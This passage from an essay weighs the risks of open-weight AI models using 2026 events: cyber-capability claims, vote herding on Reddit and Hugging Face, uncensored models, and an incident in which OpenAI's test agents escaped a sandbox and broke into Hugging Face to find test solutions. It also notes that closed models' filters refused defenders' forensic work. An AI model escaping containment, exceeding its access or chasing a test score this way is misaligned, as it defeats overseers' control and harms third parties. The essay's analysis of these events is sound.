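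However, if defenders already know of more flaws than they can fix, a model that finds others may help attackers more than defenders, because attackers don't have to repair anything. The same researcher also said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which made it easier to use.

The quiet month shows very little, because Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public. Few attacks with it were likely in May, whether or not it was dangerous. The sceptics had better evidence in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which seemed about as capable and whose release hadn't led to a catastrophe. But Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version and given only vetted defenders a less restricted one. Both companies had taken precautions, so neither case shows what would happen if anyone could download a similar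 model.

In June the research group Epoch AI checked Anthropic's claims against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, which is a working method of attacking the flaw. On an index that combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. According to Epoch AI, some earlier comparisons made the two models look equal because they used an unfinished version of Mythos, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

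The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, so earlier models might have found many of them for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Gary Marcus had collected similar doubts from other security researchers. Newport recounts in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that one of them, Philo Groves, noted that the model's much-publicised attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common security features turned off.

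Epoch AI concluded that the abilities weren't just "hype" and that, if they became widely available, people would have to repair software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. A forum member who dismissed this as more Anthropic marketing would be making the 12% mistake. Epoch AI isn't fully independent here, since some of its data came from Anthropic's reports. But it also used results from outside testers, including a government institute, and it published the findings that made Mythos look ordinary.

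Not everyone in the open-weight camp dismissed the warning. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, despite its title, treats the threat to computer systems as "far more tangible" than the biological risks people feared from GPT-4. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reported that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. These agencies don't sell AI models, though governments have interests of their own. Uren agreed with them about the danger but thought that keeping such models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle", so governments should concentrate on improving defences.

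Anthropic's forecast seems to have been too reassuring on one point. Axios reports that the company expected rivals to need six to 18 months to match the model's hacking abilities. By that summer, Epoch AI described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as another very large leap, though it found that open-weight models had not yet reached that level. The warning about Mythos was therefore exaggerated in places but correct about exploits, and precautions partly addressed the danger it described. Its most important prediction for open release was that such abilities would spread to people who won't use them safely, which could not yet be tested because no open model was strong enough.

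Anthropic then argued against a restriction on its own models. On 12 June, three days after it launched Fable 5, the American government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't easily check nationality across a shared service, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said the capability in question was widely available in other models, including GPT-5.5. About 100 security leaders signed a letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from defenders.

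The Next Web notes that the July letter in support of open weights made much the same argument, but that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to models it could monitor and withdraw, and had not proposed to give the weights away. Even so, the company stressed the danger when it had chosen the restriction itself and played it down when the government imposed one. Anyone who discounts the April warning for that reason should also discount the June reassurance, because Anthropic had at least as much money at stake in June.

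## How forums and model repositories reward some views and hide others

Members of r/LocalLLaMA decide for themselves whether to discount Anthropic's warnings, but other members' votes partly determine which opinions about those warnings they read. Reddit users vote posts and comments up or down, and by default the higher-scoring ones appear nearer the top. On Hugging Face, each model's page shows its download and like counts, and the catalogue opens with a list of trending models. Visitors vote on, like and download what they find, which influences what later visitors see.

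A comment's position alone can make a large difference to its score. Suppose a thread has 400 readers and two equally good comments, and one in ten people who read each comment votes for it. Everyone reads the comment at the top, so it gets 40 votes. Only 30 people scroll down far enough to read the other, so it gets 3. The next visitor sees the scores but can't tell that readers liked the two comments equally.

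Which views become prominent on r/LocalLLaMA and Hugging Face depends on what people there like to see and how readily they follow one another. The same process would make warnings about AI more prominent on a forum whose regulars feared it.

### What one extra vote does

A comment may have a high score because it is good, so researchers have to assign votes at random to measure the effect of the votes themselves. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, did this for five months on a news site where users rate one another's comments. They didn't name the site for legal reasons, but the Malay Mail (2013) reported that they had confirmed it was similar to Reddit. Of about 101,000 new comments, they gave roughly 4,000 a single artificial up-vote and 1,900 a single artificial down-vote, and left the rest alone.

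The artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. If five viewers in a hundred would normally have done so, six or seven now did. Later viewers followed these early votes, and the comments finished with scores 25% higher on average than untreated ones and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. Aral called the results "alarming" in MIT Sloan Management Review (2014).

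The artificial down-vote made no lasting difference on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some viewers joined in with a down-vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. He and his colleagues also found little sign that the up-vote had attracted more generous voters. The same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes to comments that had received the artificial up-vote, so at least part of the effect came from people judging a comment differently because somebody else seemed to like it.

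In this experiment, one early up-vote could raise a comment's score considerably, but one early down-vote usually didn't keep it low. A warning about misuse on r/LocalLLaMA is therefore more likely to be buried because nobody up-votes it early than because a hostile member votes it down. But offsetting a down-vote takes a reader who thinks it was unfair, and a forum where few people sympathise with the warning may not have one.

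The effect also varied with the subject. ScienceBlog reported that people followed earlier votes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on information technology or general news. Most threads on r/LocalLLaMA are about information technology. If the pattern holds there, votes on posts about which version of a model runs fastest should reflect the posts' merits fairly well, while votes on posts about regulation or a company's motives should be more prone to herding. Nobody has run the experiment on r/LocalLLaMA, so this is a guess.

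Muchnik and colleagues measured votes, not beliefs. A person can upvote a popular joke about "AI safety" without changing their estimate of any danger. The experiment gives good reason to think that a score of 600 overstates how many people would have liked a post without seeing its score, but it can't show that the post persuaded the people who upvoted it.

An earlier experiment, which Taylor praises, is closer to Hugging Face's display of downloads. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight groups and could also see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

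When people could see the counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and the most popular songs differed between groups. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but much of the rest depended on luck. Luck probably matters less for models than for songs, because developers publish test scores and hobbyists run their own tests. A model that can't write working code won't stay popular with programmers for long, even if it starts with many downloads.

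### Discussion among people who already agree

Talking can strengthen a group's views even without votes, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported the classic demonstration in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969). French secondary-school students wrote down their opinions of Charles de Gaulle, whom they mostly liked, and of Americans, whom they mostly didn't. They then discussed each question in small groups until they agreed on an answer. When they gave their own opinions again afterwards, they were more favourable to de Gaulle and more hostile to Americans.

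David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found the same with political opinions in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They put about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, into ten groups, each from a single city. Members anonymously gave their views on a climate treaty, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions before and after a discussion. The Boulder groups moved to the left on all three subjects and the Colorado Springs groups to the right. People within each group also disagreed less after the discussion.

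This can happen without anyone reasoning badly. If six people each know three arguments for publishing models and one against, but not all the same ones, they might all have heard nine for and two against by the end of a conversation. Each would sensibly become more confident, but a group that started with the opposite balance would become more confident of the opposite view. A second explanation is that people like to be at least as committed as those around them, and adjust when they discover how committed the others are.

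Like these groups, members of r/LocalLLaMA share a strong preference, in their case for models they can run themselves, and talk to one another at length. But the experimenters put people in a room and asked them to reach a joint answer, whereas forum members don't have to agree. Most members also read far more than they write, and they can follow a link to an article that contradicts everyone in the thread. People who dislike the prevailing view can leave, which makes a forum more uniform even if nobody changes their mind.

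The experimenters also knew which way each group leaned before it started talking. Nobody knows this about r/LocalLLaMA and misuse, since Lee and colleagues labelled as many comments "perceived risk high" as "perceived risk low". In their account, the forum's comments about regulation lean much more clearly in one direction. Group polarisation therefore gives a firmer prediction about members' hostility to safety laws than about their estimates of danger. It applies even less to Hugging Face, where most people exchange files without discussing anything.

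### Praise and criticism on r/LocalLLaMA

Members of r/LocalLLaMA mostly praise things that other members can use. Lee and colleagues found many grateful replies to one person who compiled test results for a large number of models and to another who shared a set of worked reasoning examples. Members also applauded someone who built an open version of the Perplexity search engine that uses a local model to answer questions from the web. That person returned after the launch to fix faults and add features that commenters had asked for.

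Members also criticise models, tools and one another. When someone posted impressive test results for a new model, experienced users accused the poster of choosing favourable tests, and others described tasks of their own that much-praised models had failed. Members complained when an update to a popular program stopped it from opening older files. Some said the community spent too much effort on training ever larger models and too little on the tools for running and testing them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he trusted only two evaluations of language models, one of which was this forum's comments.

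So the forum rewards criticism, at least when it is about something that doesn't work. Lee and colleagues sorted the shortcomings that set off discussion into several kinds, such as a model available in only one size, a dataset nobody had yet used, a tool that broke older files, or an app whose maker had kept the code private. Misuse isn't among them, but they weren't looking for it because they were studying how members develop things together. Still, one of their examples shows how misuse can be overlooked. In a thread of wishes for the next version of Google's Gemma, members asked for more languages, user-defined personas and looser content filters, treating the filters as another fault for Google to fix.

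Criticism of a model's performance also gives other members something to work on. After one person released a retrained model in a single size, commenters asked for others, and several members donated computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. A warning that the same model might help a fraudster gives readers nothing to build or test right away. The most obvious remedy is to publish less, which would deprive members of the models they came for. Moderators or members may also reasonably feel that a debate about crime belongs on another forum, since people visit this one to get models running.

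This account is plausible, but nobody, including Lee and colleagues, has measured whether posts about harm earn fewer votes. Threads attacking Anthropic over distillation scored highly even though they didn't help anyone run a model, so being off topic can't be the whole explanation. Members will evidently vote for a political post when they agree with its criticism. A proper study would compare warnings about misuse with other opinion posts of similar length and quality, since some warnings get few votes because they are vague or badly argued.

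Votes can only reflect what the voters know. If someone claims that a new program doubles the speed of a model, hundreds of members can try it the same night and quickly expose a false claim. But they can't check from home whether a model has made fraud easier. Karpathy's confidence in the forum is well founded only for claims that members can test, although both kinds appear on the same page with the same kind of score.

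### Where attention goes on Hugging Face

Nearly all downloads on Hugging Face have consistently gone to a small share of its models. In their 2024 study of 348,181 models, Osborne and colleagues found that over 70% had no downloads and that 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. By July 2026 the site had 2.96 million models, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, which summarized a Hugging Face report in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

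That summary also says 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, but in March Hugging Face had put the share at about half. New uploads can't explain the increase. If half of 2 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, and none of the 960,000 added since had been downloaded at all, the share would have risen only to about 66%. The two reports must have counted differently, so neither figure deserves much weight by itself, but both make clear that a newcomer who uploads a model should expect almost nobody to notice it.

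Even the models that people notice hold their interest for only about six weeks on average. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, had the fastest start of any model on Hugging Face, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). It collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, about two-thirds of the nearly 19,000 it had after just under three months. Evidence of misuse would normally take longer than a month to appear, because someone has to commit a crime and an investigator has to find out which model the criminal used.

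People can like a model on Hugging Face without having used it. On 28 October 2026, the trending list on the site's *Models* page included a translation model from the Chinese company Tencent with 232 likes but only 165 downloads. It stood above an Nvidia model with more than 51,000 downloads, so the list evidently isn't ranked by use. Hugging Face also has no dislike button, whereas Reddit users can lower a post's score by downvoting it. A person who thinks a model shouldn't be on Hugging Face can report it or write on its discussion page, but can't reduce its number of likes.

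### How many uncensored models there are

Three of the first 21 models on that day's trending list had "uncensored" or a similar label in their names. Two of the three displayed more than 1.7 million downloads each, and one of those two generates images. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags of this kind, about 0.2% of all models on the site. A single day's list is far too small a sample to generalise from, but it shows how a visitor who sees one such model in every seven can think they are much more common than a full count would show.

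The most detailed count, in Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), is older and broader. Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of Hugging Face's models for words that suggest weakened safeguards, kept only the models that write text, and found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. The search terms included "roleplay", which some developers probably apply to models whose refusals they haven't touched. The 2026 count of 6,500 covers fewer labels, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. NPR's count for a single method of removing refusals meanwhile grew tenfold in about two years.

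Sokhansanj also tested a selection of the models with requests for election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways to get around regulations. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the requests and modified ones with 74.1%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. This shows that most of the modified models work as labelled, although a model can comply with a request without giving a criminal useful help. Over half of the 8,608 came in GGUF, the format that hobbyists use on home computers.

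Downloads of these models are also concentrated, with the top 5% of uploaders accounting for over 60%. But as Sokhansanj points out, download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Someone who fetches the same model onto a new cloud computer every morning adds a download a day, while a company that fetches it once and serves it to 10,000 customers adds only one. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many separate people download a model, and for some repositories it shows no download count at all.

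### Why large numbers make a practice look normal

A newcomer who sees an uncensored model with 1.7 million downloads learns, roughly, that using such models is common. Psychologists call a belief about what other people do a descriptive norm, and a belief about what they approve of an injunctive norm. People easily go from believing that something is common to believing that others approve of it. This is especially easy on Hugging Face, where the uncensored model has the same kind of page, with the same counters, as models from Google and Alibaba, and where the company could have removed it but hasn't.

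Scam victims don't know which model wrote the message they received, so a model's page would look much the same if the model were helping a few hundred fraudsters. A newcomer who sees many downloads and no mention of trouble on the page may mistake this for evidence that the model can't be doing much harm.

The download count is decent evidence that most users are harmless. If most of the people behind the 1.7 million downloads were criminals, the police would surely have noticed, so nearly all of them must want the model for stories, role-play or questions that other models refuse to answer. That fits what members of r/LocalLLaMA say about themselves. But the harm a release adds depends on what the worst few users do with it, however many others are harmless.

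No study has tested whether seeing the counts displayed on uncensored models changes anyone's view of the risk. Hugging Face could easily test this by hiding the counts from a random half of new users for a month, then asking both groups how common and how dangerous they think such models are.

### Removals and the content policy

Hugging Face's staff can take a model down regardless of these numbers. They first faced that decision in public in the summer of 2022, as Gorwa and Veale (2024) recount in *Moderating model marketplaces*. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had trained one of EleutherAI's language models on more than 130 million posts from a section of the message board 4chan notorious for far-right hate. He called the result GPT-4chan, used it in a chatbot that posted on 4chan more than 30,000 times, and put the model on Hugging Face,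 where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

A graduate student tried the model four times with harmless tweets and described the results on its discussion page. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Three days after the upload, Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, wrote there that he found the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He was still willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings about its limits and switched off the features that let people use it without technical skill. The company had no content policy covering the case, and its staff eventually decided to block access completely.

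One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool", which is also Weidmann's argument. Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools and think this makes them hard to moderate. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks a rule, but the same model might help a researcher detect hate speech and help someone else produce it. They add that a model can do more damage than a single offensive post, because somebody can connect it to a program that publishes its output automatically.

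In this case a discussion of harm did get attention and change the outcome, partly because anyone could check the complaint in a minute by typing a sentence into the demonstration. A casual user would find it much harder to verify a claim that a model makes it easier to break into computers, so a discussion page is a weaker safeguard against such risks.

Hugging Face now has a content policy, which Stokel-Walker says prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy, read strictly, does not cover most uncensored models, since a person who removes a model's refusals may only want answers without lectures. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, called uncensored models "certainly problematic", though his company sells protection against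 cyberattacks.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader explicitly marketed for offensive cyberattacks. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still had several other models on the site with their refusals removed. One was another version of GLM-5.3, whose files users could open after accepting certain conditions. Models that other people had marketed for attacks also remained, including one whose makers said they had tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

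The company may have too few people to review uploads. Users created about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网, or more than 6,500 a day, so staff presumably rely on automatic checks and complaints. That could explain why they missed some models in October, but it is a poor excuse for leaving up models whose descriptions advertise attacks, since a simple search for those words would find them. Access conditions are a weak substitute for removal because a criminal can accept them as easily as a researcher can, though they deter people who are only curious and may record who asked for the files.

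Removing the model with the frankest label while leaving similar ones up also shows uploaders which words to avoid. They can give the same files a vaguer name, and people who want them will soon learn it. Stokel-Walker's and Sokhansanj's figures both depend on uploaders labelling their models honestly, so this kind of enforcement could make the number of uncensored models appear to fall while the models stayed on the site.

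## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and its two readings

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. The agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to find out what the agents had done. People on both sides of the dispute over open release took the incident as support for their existing views, some before anyone knew whose models the agents ran on.

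### From the break-in to OpenAI's admission

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and switched off the filters it applies to customers' requests. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software connected to the sandbox and got out. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test and broke in to look for them. OpenAI (2026) described them as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal."

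*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, traces much of this persistence to problems the agents couldn't solve. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The agents reached the company's internal systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

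Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent records of the attack to closed models through commercial interfaces. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours, when this would usually have taken days, and the passwords and keys mentioned in the records stayed on those machines.

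The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

Some retellings gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face did. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face said that its monitoring system, helped by language models it didn't name, raised the alarm, and that GLM-5.2 analysed the records afterwards. The closed models' refusals were also partial. Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

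OpenAI took several days to realise that it was the attacker. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that after the announcement of 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. Three days later, OpenAI's own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that they had already been cancelled, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It publicly acknowledged responsibility the next day.

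### A warning about open models, or about closed companies

Perrigo reports that many people saw the break-in as a sign that worse attacks would come once open-weight models caught up with the closed ones that had carried it out. OpenAI's agents had been running with reduced safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open model can reduce its safeguards too. OpenAI could also deactivate and lock away the research model mainly responsible, which nobody can do to a model that thousands of people have copied.

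Tests suggested that open models were catching up with closed ones at computer attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (2026), that the gap was shrinking between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier". He published this on 20 July, a day before OpenAI's admission gave readers reason to doubt that the most advanced closed models were under control.

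OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that open-source models would soon have comparable abilities. Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the break-in for the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Supporters of open weights drew a different lesson. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that a few leading companies had presented open models as the danger and their own well-guarded models as the protection. But in the break-in, he wrote, a closed model had attacked, other closed models had refused to help the victim, and an open model had helped it. Ng called this "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". Sanfilippo drew a similar lesson about closed companies.

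Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also locates the danger inside a closed company, but her conclusion has little to do with open weights. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she argues that American policy focuses on testing models before release and so misses the ones that companies use internally. No existing policy on the risks of such models would have required either company to report the incident. She suggests running the standard tests on each company's best models every few months, whether or not the company plans to release them.

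Some people drew conclusions before OpenAI came forward. On 20 July, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quoted David Sacks, the former White House adviser, as saying there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese ones would perform. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that his company had probably stopped the attack before the people behind it joined in, though it turned out that no people were behind it. In OpenAI's announcement the next day, Delangue said the incident "proves a point we've long believed", that no single company working in secret can solve AI safety.

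Delangue's practical advice, to keep a model that won't refuse during an emergency, is sound whoever the attacker was. But he was already recommending open models on 20 July, when the attacker might still have been a criminal using an uncensored open-weight model, as his company had acknowledged in its disclosure. That would have been awkward for Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of such models.

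### The open letter and the alliance

Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, signed an open letter on 24 July. The letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), doesn't mention the break-in. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to dissuade the American government from banning or limiting open-weight models on safety grounds.

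Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models cheaply, create competition, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. On safety, they admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find faults in a model anyone can examine. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail without outsiders noticing, and that a country that relies on a few of them has single points of failure.

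The signatories therefore claim that restricting weights would be worse than releasing them, not that release adds no danger. Their letter supports this claim with the history of open-source software and reasoning about defence, but includes no estimate of how much attackers would gain.

Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August. A day later there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's page for *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Those who joined after the launch include OpenAI, Google, Amazon, EleutherAI, Unsloth, and the makers of Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models at home. The list is good evidence of how widely the AI industry opposes restrictions, but many signatories profit from open models, so the number of signatories adds little to the case that releasing them is safe.

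Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to build and share open tools for computer security. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* counted 27 founding members, while Nvidia's own announcement lists about 120 partners. Their contributions include a Microsoft system in which several agents search for bugs and check one another's findings. Hugging Face contributes Safetensors, a model file format that prevents downloaded files from running hidden code, the kind of danger members of r/LocalLLaMA worried about.

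Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls the break-in "a clear reminder" that defenders need advanced open systems. It also calls for closed models and for "clear rules against malicious misuse". The announcement stresses that misuse is "not unique to open systems", whereas a letter that many of the same companies had signed three days earlier calls the risks of open weights "distinct". Both statements are true, because criminals misuse closed models too, but nobody can withdraw an open model once it is published. The announcement leaves out that difference, which is the one that matters most to marginal risk.

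### Amodei's reply and Alexander's neutrality

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. Amodei argued that this would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI for its own army and police, which it could do whether or not anyone published the weights.

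He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that targeted laws and contracts should deal with distillation. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared that attackers would benefit more, because a capable model might speed up an attack while a defence against a new virus would still take years to produce and distribute. He wanted mandatory tests before release to settle such questions, and he thought the tests would have to be global and include China.

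Amodei was partly answering a stronger claim than the signatories had made. They wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they also stated flatly that open models "broaden defensive capability", without considering how much the same models help attackers, and his objection to that is fair. His statement doesn't mention the break-in, although Anthropic's models had refused to do much of Hugging Face's forensic work. If he had explained how Anthropic would help the next defender in that position, he would have addressed the best argument for open models that month.

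Scott Alexander, a blogger who counts himself among AI safety advocates, took neither side in his Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that most AI safety organisations had also stayed quietly neutral, and that he knew of none that made opposition to open weights central to its campaigning. He doubts that open weights will last, but he would rather wait for this to become clear than spend effort on a ban.

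Alexander worries less about open models taking over than about people misusing them. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so if companies had their own models under control, they would have time to prepare for dangerous open ones. He thinks governments ignore approaching threats but react strongly after the first harm. He also thinks AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack, or a wave of expensive hacking, to bring a ban before anything much worse happens. In his view, fighting for the ban now would fail and use up the safety movement's goodwill. He also sees value in people owning their AI outright, and thinks those who defend this deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

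He acknowledges the main weakness, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt a small attack in the interval. Another weakness is that nobody can recall a released model, so a ban passed after the first disaster would leave the model that caused it in circulation, along with any others already published. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models released before the ban cannot do much damage, even after people have spent years improving them.

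### What the break-in is evidence for

The break-in is strong evidence that AI agents can carry out a long and complicated attack without human direction, because it would have been very unlikely if they couldn't. Epoch AI wasn't surprised by this ability because several tests had already pointed to it, so people who had followed those tests had little to learn from the break-in. It should have mattered much more to people who think publishing weights is harmless because they see language models as glorified autocomplete.

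The break-in also supports the claim that a closed company can lose control of its own models. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in July did not understand what was happening. This is evidence of poor oversight more than of uncontrollable models. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

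The break-in is only weak evidence that the danger lies in closed companies rather than open models. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that open release is already dangerous and that it isn't. If it is, they expect 30% of major attacks by AI agents to come from open models, and if it isn't, 10%. The chance that any one of these attacks came from a closed model is then 70% in the first case and 90% in the second, so learning that this attacker was closed should lower their estimate that open release is dangerous from 50% to about 44%.

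Even that small change is justified only if an open model could have mounted such an attack in July 2026. A joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3, a leading open model, performed "significantly below" the latest closed models of this kind. Epoch AI also judged that open-weight models were not yet capable enough. If no open model was good enough, the attacker would have been a closed model whether or not open release was dangerous, so the estimate should stay at 50%.

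Ng wrote that open models had "almost caught up" with the best closed ones, and others also stress how small the gap is. This raises a further difficulty for them, because if Ng is right, the moment that safety advocates fear is also close.

Safety advocates predict that a model this capable would be dangerous if anyone could download it, and the break-in makes that prediction more credible. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, but people who run an open model at home don't have to use these protections.

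But the agents that drove the incident also used an enormous amount of computing, which few individuals could pay for, and they were pursuing a test score, not money. The break-in also doesn't help predict when open models will reach this level. Epoch AI warned that the strongest closed models had jumped above the previous trend, so open models might not catch up after the usual lag of some months. Nor can we infer from the break-in how well defended other companies will be by then. Anyone who treats it as proof that open release will cause a wave of such attacks is relying on assumptions about computing costs, motives, timing and defences.

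The evidence for open models is more direct on defence. The refusals delayed the victim during an emergency. GLM-5.2 worked, and running it in-house kept stolen credentials away from other companies. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training institute SANS, co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident. He advises defenders to test an open-weight model in advance, and doesn't think that asking a closed provider for an exception is an adequate fallback.

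The incident gives much less support to the letter's claim that defenders need models of "comparable" ability. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the attacking models but still good enough to read the records. A supporter of restrictions could fairly reply that models already published are enough for this work, so the incident gives no reason to publish stronger ones. Finding and repairing flaws before an attacker exploits them might require a stronger model, but Hugging Face didn't use GLM-5.2 for that here.

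OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models only after the break-in, so the incident can't show whether such a programme would have served it just as well. Open weights also help some defenders more than others. Commenting on the disclosure, one reader noted that Hugging Face had spare graphics cards and asked whether a small organisation could manage with a much smaller model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's compact Spark computers would run GLM-5.2.

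Sacks drew a stronger conclusion from the refusals than they support. They show that safeguards have drawbacks, but the agents attacked Hugging Face while many of OpenAI's safeguards were switched off, so the incident also shows the danger of running agents without them. It is a much stronger argument for better ways of telling defenders from attackers than for removing limits for everyone.

Schneier asked his readers to imagine that the attacker had been a Chinese company's model, which he thought would have caused an international crisis. This is a good check on both sides. If a stripped-down copy of an open model had broken in, many safety advocates would have called it proof that open release is dangerous, so they should accept the real event as evidence against trusting closed companies. Supporters of open weights who blame closed development for this attack would likewise have to put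 some of the blame on open release if an open model had done it.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist Yoav Artzi points to one advantage of closed development that the incident did illustrate. When a company's model breaks into a system, the victim has somebody to hold liable. He reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million to benefit its platform. A victim might never find whoever ran a downloaded model. But Hugging Face hadn't identified its attacker either. It learned who was responsible because OpenAI found the evidence in its own records and came forward.

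## How far the evidence supports the low-risk judgement

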